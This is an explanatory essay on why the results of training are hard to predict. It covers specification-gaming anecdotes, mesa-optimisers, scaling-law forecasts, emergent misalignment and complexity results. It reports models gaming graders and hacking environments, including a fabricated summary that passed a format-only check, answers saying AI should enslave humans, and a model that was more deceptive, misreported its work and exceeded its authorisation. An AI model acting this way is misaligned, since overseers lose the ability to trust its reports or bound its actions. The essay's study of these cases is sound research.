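In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn used a program to search for complex forms of *entanglement*, a quantum link between particles of light. The program assembled virtual experiments from standard optical parts. It could use two crystals, and he expected each to produce a pair of particles with three possible matching colours. He therefore took 3 × 3 = 9 combinations to be the upper limit, but a week later he found that the program had reached ten.

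Krenn and his supervisor needed several days of discussion to understand the result. In the program's arrangement, the particles all came from the first crystal or all came from the second, and quantum physics allowed both possibilities to exist at once. The crystal of origin therefore became an extra property that could be entangled. The technique resembled an experiment from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know about, but nobody had previously connected the technique with this kind of entanglement.

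### Telling a breakthrough from a bug

A score of ten when the maximum should be nine could also mean the simulator is wrong. In several other cases from the two collections, a high score was a false success.

| Task | What the objective rewarded | What training returned | How researchers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the game *Pokémon Red* | Screens unlike those already seen | An agent that stayed near animated water and flowers | It stopped exploring the first town |
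| Win battles in *StarCraft II* | Winning | Agents that left the area in which they had control, so the game's built-in AI fought for them | They watched the agents after rewards had risen |
| Find the Oracle in the dungeon game *NetHack* | Being next to the Oracle | An agent that ate a mould and hallucinated until a monster looked like the Oracle | They examined runs after an unprecedented 40% success rate |
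| Brake a landing aircraft | Low mechanical stress | Forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero | Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once |
| Find low-energy arrangements of carbon | Low energy | All the atoms at the same point | Physicists saw that this was impossible |

In the aircraft case, an improbably good result led the researcher to a bug. Babak Hodjat also suspected a bug when evolution returned a program that seemed to have too few rules for its task of selecting and forwarding one of several signals. He tested it on every possible input and it was right every time. The program relied on the order in which the computer evaluated the rules, so it needed fewer of them. Neither researcher could have told from the score alone whether he had a real solution.

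### When the returned solution itself searches

An agent that runs past a coin may have learned only a habit of moving right. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training could also return a *mesa-optimiser*, a program that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. It would compare possible actions or plans by an internal standard that the programmers did not write and that might match theirs only in situations like those in training.

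A training method might return a program that itself searches for solutions, partly because search can be compact. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a lot of information, while a general procedure for finding a way through mazes can be short. A training method that favours simple programs might therefore return the general procedure, even if it trained on only one maze.

The other reason is that preparing for many different situations in advance is expensive. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, in which training chooses *x* to maximise

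(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total training effort available, N is the number of situations that each need a different response, and x is how much the program itself searches when it meets one of them. Producing a program that can search this much takes f(x) of the training effort, and the rest is divided among the N situations.

Suppose each unit of search ability uses ten units of training effort that could otherwise go towards preparing for particular situations. With five situations, each loses two units of preparation and gains one from search, so search isn't worth having. With a hundred situations, each loses only a tenth of a unit and still gains one. The model therefore favours search in varied environments, though Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of its assumptions are questionable.

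In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Hubinger and colleagues offered theory rather than examples, and believed that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, which are learned models that themselves carry out optimisation. They cited experiments in which networks learned optimisation procedures, which shows that this is possible. But the best Go and chess programs they discussed used a search procedure that people had written.

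We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a program searches in this sense. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it. More recent language models write out reasoning that can look like a search. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. The model read the scoring code, which checked only the format of each answer, and then made up a summary in that format. A trained model can therefore find a loophole while people are using it, though the test doesn't establish that the model contains a fixed objective of its own.

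### How often does it happen?

One objection to these anecdotes is that people chose them because they were surprising. Lehman and colleagues picked theirs from 90 submissions and call them "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. Nobody counted the projects that went as planned, so the collections could look much the same whether such surprises happened in one project in ten or one in a thousand.

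The stories show that optimisers can surprise their makers, and that different methods can produce similar surprises. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground, and got tall, rigid ones that simply fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced similar body shapes. To find out how often such surprises happen, researchers have to count all the runs, including those where nothing unexpected occurred.

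Several recent studies of language models have mostly measured whether a finished model takes an improper shortcut in a new task, rather than whether training itself returned an unintended solution. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on general tasks but over 30% on research engineering tasks. It also cites a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3, playing chess against a stronger opponent, hacked the game environment in 88% of runs.

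Rates vary so widely that no single figure can describe how often models exploit loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's rate of exploiting them in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. Shortcut rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning increases reward hacking, but the two models also differed in other parts of their later training. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks took more shortcuts on harder versions, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean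 that a model never takes them.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the same pattern in four pairs of models. In each pair, the version with additional reinforcement learning gamed its tasks between 32% and 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier versions had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated tasks to use the loopholes. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some runs in most of the eight settings, which included recording invalid sales to reach a quota and writing code to satisfy a faulty test. But the researchers built a loophole into every setting, so their rates don't measure how often loopholes occur in ordinary work.

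More capable models do not necessarily game their tests more. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between coding models' results on visible and held-out tests was smaller for stronger models, though it never disappeared. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking had declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had merely moved to harder tasks.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, describes the evidence on reward hacking from two studies as a "consistent weak positive signal". According to the review, the studies already show that models can behave this way, and the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

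### Which surprises could a careful designer have foreseen?

Most of these solutions seem obvious once someone has explained them. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning that something happened, to overestimate how predictable it was. Even so, some cases were clearly easier to foresee than others.

A designer who looked for the highest-scoring way to play CoastRunners, rather than the best way to race, might have noticed that the targets came back. Someone checking the food experiment could have spotted the alternating order. Thaman's benchmark also suggests that ordinary precautions can prevent many shortcuts. In one task, o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them. When Thaman removed access to the file, the model did the task honestly. Simple measures like this reduced shortcuts across the benchmark by 87.7% without lowering the success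 rate. But Thaman had designed the tasks with shortcuts in them and so knew where to look, which makes the figure optimistic for other designers.

Other surprises were predictable only to specialists. A reinforcement-learning system controlled the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, but it used magnetic coils intended for another purpose and put the machine under mechanical strain. The reactor's physicists knew this was a bad idea, but the objective did not include that knowledge, so the system could use the coils until the team removed them from its available actions. An evolutionary algorithm likewise designed an excellent optical system with one lens more than 20 metres thick, which any optical engineer would have ruled out if asked.

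Some solutions exploit bugs that probably nobody knew about beforehand. An evolutionary algorithm playing the video game *Q\*bert* found a sequence of moves that stopped the game from advancing to the next level and earned almost a million points. The previous record for such programs was about 24,000. The game's original developers had not known about the bug, although people had played *Q\*bert* for decades.

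Fixing one loophole does not always make the next solution predictable. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some of the creatures were tall towers that stood still. He then scored them instead by the height reached by whichever part of the body had started lowest. The new winners had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled over so that the foot of the pole swung up. Their scores were nearly ten times better, and Krcah discovered why only when he watched them move.

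The humanoid that slid along on its hips also had a precedent. Researchers in a 2015 study assumed that a six-legged robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but an evolutionary algorithm turned it upside down and made it walk on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues described this result in 2018, several years before Batra and colleagues made the same assumption about their humanoid. Anyone who remembered the earlier result could have predicted that the humanoid might move without using its feet, but not that it would use its hips.

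## What can developers predict before training, and what do they learn only afterwards?

Developers of large language models make formal forecasts before their most expensive training runs. These runs cost too much to repeat with different settings, so developers first train a series of small models and extrapolate from them. The forecasts are most accurate for the loss, the number that training directly lowers.

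### Forecasting the loss

Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the *compute*, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers call a formula for such a curve a *scaling law*. The most widely used one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models:

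L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Researchers find the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

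Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the original results off a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. With ten times the parameters and text, it gives 2.13. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 12.6 and 8.4, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Compute grows roughly in proportion to N × D, so the larger model needs about a hundred times as much.

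OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss with a simpler law, whose only input was compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which had been kept out of the training data.

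More recently, Marin, a project that publishes its models and training methods, trained a series of language models called Delphi. It registered a forecast of the loss for the largest one, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the run.

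Developers can therefore know the final loss quite precisely without knowing any of the parameters that will produce it.

### A forecast can be underspecified too

A scaling law is itself a small learning system. The formula is the template, the five constants are the parameters, the finished runs are the training data, and an optimiser searches for the constants that fit best. It can fail in the same ways as a larger one.

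Hoffmann and colleagues' optimiser stopped too early because they averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the resulting constants fitted the data noticeably worse than the constants they estimated themselves. For small models, though, the formulas with the two sets of constants hardly differ.

| Parameters | Tokens of text | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
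|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.90 | 1.96 |

The curve is nearly flat by the last row, so the gap of 0.06 there corresponds to a large difference in compute. If the corrected formula is right, a developer who wanted a loss of 1.90 would need about 21 times as much compute as the original formula predicted.

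The original constants also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens of text per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their own large model, Chinchilla. The corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that one ratio can serve for models of very different sizes because the exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio hardly changes as compute grows.

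Better optimisation doesn't remove all the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual formula in the usual way to four published series of training runs. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute implied for a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

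Part of that range came from poor fitting, because the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also built an artificial example in which two curves were both within 1% of the best possible fit and differed by a factor of 74.6. This is another Rashomon set, this time with five parameters. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that developers report the whole range of forecasts that fit the data, instead of whichever curve the optimiser returned.

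Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the usual formula described Hoffmann and colleagues' runs well when they fitted it to all of them. Its predictions got worse when they fitted it only to the smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. Their own formula treats training as noisy descent on a simple bowl-shaped surface, and its forecasts stayed accurate at up to 1,000 times the compute. They tested it on models with up to two billion parameters, so its accuracy on anything like a commercial system is still unproven.

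Marin's result shows that a careful series of small runs can support a very accurate forecast. By the corrected formula, a 0.2% error in the loss of a model that size is only about as large as the improvement from a tenth more compute. Other developers can't assume that their forecasts will be as accurate. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, measurement and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the runs behind it rather than a universal theorem.

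### Why the loss doesn't determine the abilities

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most abilities affect only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it gives the right answers from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.1, but its overall loss drops by only 0.00045. Marin's forecast was accurate to about 0.004, so a forecast that accurate could be correct whether or not the model had learned to add.

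Developers who want to predict an ability therefore have to measure it in their small models. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI reports that its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the other five, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

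The method only works for problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because if they always fail there is no trend to extend. Trends can also reverse. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. OpenAI gives this as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict.

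*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Lourie and colleagues, examines how common such irregularities are. "Downstream" tasks test what a model can do, as opposed to measuring its loss. On many tasks, scores fell as models grew, jumped suddenly or followed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on small models, cites their finding that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Changing the training text or the text used to measure the loss could also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues took all their data from two earlier projects, and they accept that better measurements might make more tasks predictable.

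Developers can predict results better when they change only a model's size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which test accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. But language models usually go through further training after they learn to predict text, and according to the same paper, this can make models that used similar amounts of compute differ widely in ability.

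Developers who are not the first to reach a given loss can sometimes predict what their model will be able to do by looking at an existing model with the same loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities beforehand. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the models having similar training data. The method also can't be used for the model people most want to know about, one with a lower loss than any before it, because there is no existing model to compare it with.

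### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues (2022) reported *emergent* abilities, which were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that such abilities are hard to predict because the smaller models' scores all look the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jump often comes from how researchers score the test. If a task has ten steps that each succeed independently, and a single mistake spoils the result, the chance of completing the task is the chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power.

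| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model in the first row would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the ability appeared between the second and third rows, although the model had been improving at the individual steps all along.

If the developer scores the steps separately, she can see the trend and use it to forecast the score for the whole task. This prevents many of the surprises, but only if she can identify the steps and their failures are more or less independent. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole task done. The system now completes it 60% of the time instead of 11%, so they may start to use a system that was previously worthless to them.

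A smoother score doesn't always make the result predictable, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later examined why. On multiple-choice tests, much of the difficulty in predicting the score comes from the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. If the three wrong answers get 20% each, the model picks the right one. If one of them gets 45%, it picks that instead. Forecasting the probability of the right answer is therefore not enough to predict the score, which also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

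In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues identified another source of sudden gains, random variation between training runs. They trained many models at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed, and tested whether the models could add longer numbers than those in their training examples. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. With some seeds, performance seemed to leap at a certain size, while with others it rose smoothly.

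For example, suppose models in the low cluster score 10% and those in the high cluster 90%, and the share of runs that end in the high cluster is 20% for small models, 50% for medium ones and 80% for large ones. The average score then rises evenly, from 26% to 50% to 74%. But a developer who trains one model of each size could easily get 10%, 10% and 90%, and would naturally attribute the jump to size. The BERT models that differed so much on swapped sentences are a similar case, except that they were all the same size. Even with a perfect forecast of the average, a developer who can do only one run at full size could not tell in advance which cluster it will end in.

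### Conduct that nobody trained for

Developers know which abilities they hope for and can test small models for them. They have a harder time predicting how a system will behave in situations unrelated to its training examples.

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, such as those that recommended dangerous actions or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

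In one control experiment, models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. In another, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. The effect apparently depended on context that made the code look like a betrayal of the user, and checking how well the model learned to write the code would not have revealed this.

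Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field to rate how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible experimental results. The list included the real results, which respondents rated as highly surprising. This is better evidence than most claims of surprise because respondents gave their ratings before they knew what had happened, so hindsight was less likely to affect them. However, the survey covered only one finding, and the researchers ran it because they already suspected that the finding was unusual.

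Researchers proposed explanations later, and these conflict. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have supported the competing explanations with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

Follow-up studies also disagree about how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve openly available models, both with over 200 billion parameters. The models learned their intended task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. A developer who tests a model repeatedly during training may therefore catch such a change in time to return to an earlier version.

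*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it fragile. Seemingly minor properties of the training data could determine whether the misalignment lasted or could be reversed, even when the content stayed the same. Developers therefore need to know which properties matter before they can rely on an earlier experiment to predict the outcome.

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites research in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers applied different judges or thresholds to the same answers, so it compares each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same kind and measures eight types of misconduct separately. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice were more likely to recommend something harmful. Someone who had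 seen only one of these cases could have predicted that models in the other would misbehave, but not how.

### Forecasting behaviour from the training data

Several research groups have since tried to predict such effects before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that estimates how a dataset will change a model without fine-tuning the model on it. In the reported timings, the estimate took between a tenth and just over a quarter as long as fine-tuning. In one test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the method predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers, but it appeared in 63.4% after fine-tuning. Simpler checks of the training examples' keywords and meaning put the risk at zero.

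A developer with an estimate of 23% could have removed the data or tested the fine-tuned model more carefully. But she would still have expected the behaviour in only a minority of answers, when it actually appeared in most of them.

The model's state before fine-tuning also contains some information about what will go wrong. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) recorded the internal activity that test questions produced in a model before its narrow training, and from this predicted detailed alignment scores after the training, which vary a good deal from question to question. *An Emergent Mirage*, by contrast, found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. The models' internal representations swung back and forth during training whether their behaviour was getting better or worse. Both results can be true, since it may be easier to predict which questions will draw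 misaligned answers than when misalignment will start.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training on examples that express certain values will also change behaviour that involves other values. This is close to what a developer needs to know when choosing a model's character.

Methods that test for a particular behaviour work only if somebody has thought of that behaviour. Before 2025, few people would have checked a set of programming exercises for its effect on a model's opinions about humanity. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a more open-ended method. A language model reads the dataset and lists, from most to least likely, the changes it predicts in a model trained on that data, including changes on unrelated topics. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and based on an identifiable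 feature of the data. This could widen the search considerably, but a model that learned from human writing may well overlook the same possibilities that human experts do.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Commercial developers still rely heavily on testing the finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as its most aligned model. One new test gave the model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether it went beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without the usual safeguards, and that Astra never did.

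Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

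Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a possible reason for the pause. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that keeps trying might also keep going when it should stop and ask. That connection is easy to see in hindsight, but OpenAI learned that this model fell short by testing it, after paying for the training.

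The predecessor's good behaviour was a poor guide to its successor's, even though OpenAI had developed both versions and released the first only weeks earlier. The press reports don't include the scores or what OpenAI had expected, so they don't establish whether the result surprised the people who trained the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 instead of GPT-6.1, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 had not entirely gone away.

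Tests after training have limits too. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's test, but Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two tests put the model in different situations, and developers could not have inferred either result from the other. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes it harder to know whether good behaviour in a test will continue in use. OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated use drawn from the company's internal traffic on its programming tool, Codex.

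The table ranks what a developer might want to know by how well she can predict it before training.

| What she wants to know | Prediction before training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss of a larger model trained in the same way | Good, if the small runs are well designed | Forecasts for GPT-4 and for Marin's largest Delphi model |
| Scores on tasks that small models sometimes solve | Good for some tasks, poor for others | HumanEval forecasts; reliable trends in as few as 39% of tasks |
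| Compute needed to reach a much lower loss | Rough | Equally good fits that differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in Mlodozeniec and Frei |
| Whether a dataset will cause a particular unwanted behaviour | Rough, and better for direction than for size | 23.2% predicted and 63.4% observed in *From Data to Behavior* |
| Whether one run will gain an ability that small models lack | Mostly by testing | High and low clusters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* |
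| Unwanted behaviour that nobody has thought of | Only by testing, if the tests happen to reveal it | Emergent misalignment and the survey of researchers |
| Whether a new version will stay within its authorisation | Only by testing, and results differ between tests | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra |

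## Could anyone work out the result without running the training?

In one sense, anyone can work out what training will return by running it. The same code, data and seed produce the same parameters as long as the computer does the arithmetic in the same way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the AI safety group ARC (the Alignment Research Center), gives DeepMind's AlphaZero as an extreme example. AlphaZero learned board games without any training data, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to determine everything about it.

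Someone who has that short description still doesn't know how AlphaZero plays. They would have to run the training to find out, unless some shortcut gives the same answer for less work. The claim that nobody can predict the result is a law if no shortcut can exist, but only a description of current knowledge if one exists and nobody has found it.

### Getting the same result twice

Even running the same training again can give a different result, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a graphics processor may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and that different hardware adds the parts in a different order. A training run can therefore repeat exactly on one machine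 but give a different result on another.

Such differences can grow during training, as Summers and Dinneen's single-bit change did. Engineers can prevent them, with some trade-offs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, although runs quickly became less sensitive to such changes as training went on. A shortcut that only approximates the first steps is therefore likely to predict the wrong parameters, even if the approximation is very close.

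Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that sensitivity to the starting parameters, sensitivity to the training data and feedback between successive updates are all fundamental to how networks learn. They conclude that some of our difficulty in understanding training may be permanent. That may be right, but sensitivity alone doesn't make the result unknowable. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't measure every gust of wind, a programmer can know every starting parameter exactly.

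### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as printing the word "stop" at some point. This holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof relies on Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program, whether it prints "stop". To find out whether a program P finishes, someone could write a new program that runs P with its printing turned off and then prints "stop". The new program prints "stop" exactly when P finishes, so the procedure would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

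Undecidability limits prediction more than sensitivity to small changes does. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) quotes a description of chaotic systems as ones that amplify ignorance of the starting point, whereas some aspects of an undecidable system's long-term behaviour are unpredictable even to someone who knows the starting point completely.

However, Rice's theorem depends on programs that might run forever. A training run with a fixed number of steps always finishes, and anyone can then read off the parameters. The four-sensor robot has only sixteen possible inputs, so anyone can check everything its controller does. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but not the prediction of a particular training run. The relevant question for a particular run is how much work the prediction takes.

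### Finding a solution and finding the one that comes back

The most exact result on this question concerns an older optimiser, the *simplex method*. It solves linear programs, which are problems of maximising a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits.

Suppose a café bakes cakes and biscuits. A tray of cakes takes two hours in the oven and earns 2, and a tray of biscuits takes one hour and earns 1. The oven is free for eight hours, and the café can sell at most three trays of cakes and four of biscuits. Both products earn 1 per hour of oven time, so every plan that fills the oven earns 8, the most possible.

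The simplex method checks only "corners", plans where enough limits apply at once to fix both quantities. It starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there isn't one. Its inventor, George Dantzig, chose between moves by increasing whichever quantity adds the most profit per unit.

If the café starts by baking nothing, the rule adds cakes first, because a tray of cakes earns more than a tray of biscuits. It adds cakes up to the limit of three trays, then fills the last two hours with biscuits. If the café starts with four trays of biscuits and no cakes, the rule adds two trays of cakes and stops. The two plans are equally good, so predicting which one the method will return requires knowing where it starts and what it does next.

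Working out the result takes two steps in this example, but it can be much harder in general. Finding *some* best plan is easy in the technical sense, since some methods can do it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But Fearnley and Savani (2014) proved in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* that finding the plan Dantzig's rule returns is *PSPACE-complete*.

PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the set, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving them all. One example is deciding which player can force a win in a version of chess for boards of any size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems,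 but nobody has proved this.

For the proof, Fearnley and Savani built problems in which the optimiser's steps carry out a long calculation. One part works as a clock. The rest contains two copies of a logic circuit, which take turns calculating a result and copying it back as the next input. If the circuit handles 50 bits, it can run about 10^15 times before the optimiser stops, and the solution the optimiser returns contains the final answer. A quick way to find that solution would therefore quickly give the answer to the whole calculation.

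Finding the plan a method returns can be harder than finding a best plan only when several plans tie for best. If there is only one best plan, every correct method returns it, just as three receipts were enough to determine the café's prices. But Fearnley and Savani also proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether Dantzig's rule will ever bring a particular variable into use during its run, and that result doesn't depend on ties.

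Some optimisers have a shortcut to the result, even when the search is long. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014) identifies another of Dantzig's rules whose path is easy to predict, although the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### The same question for gradient descent

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, proved a similar result for gradient descent. Their learner cycles through a fixed list of examples and updates its weights after each one. Deciding whether the first weight, which starts at zero, will ever become positive is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, even for a linear classifier or a network with one hidden layer.

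The examples are chosen so that the updates work as a logic circuit. A weight of +1 stands for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for "not yet calculated". Each pass through the examples runs the circuit once, and the output becomes the input for the next pass.

In their examples with a linear classifier, the weights still end up close to a single best setting, so someone could predict roughly where they would settle, but not the detail. Chatziafratis and colleagues think a result like theirs is probably impossible for ordinary linear regression, the method used to find the café's prices.

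*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) showed that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it updates on one example at a time and the network starts with specially constructed parameters, which don't depend on what it will learn. Anyone who could predict the result of training for every network and every starting point could therefore also predict the result of every efficient learning algorithm.

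An optimiser that averages over all the examples at each step can fail to learn a rule if its gradients contain some noise. Suppose a robot has 30 sensors and should stop when an odd number of sensors in some secret group are on. There are about a billion possible groups, and the rules for any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. The average gradient is therefore almost the same whichever group is correct, and noise hides the difference. A network that sees one example at a time can be set up to store the examples and work out the group. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) reports that, with precise enough arithmetic, gradient descent on all the examples at once can also imitate any learning algorithm.

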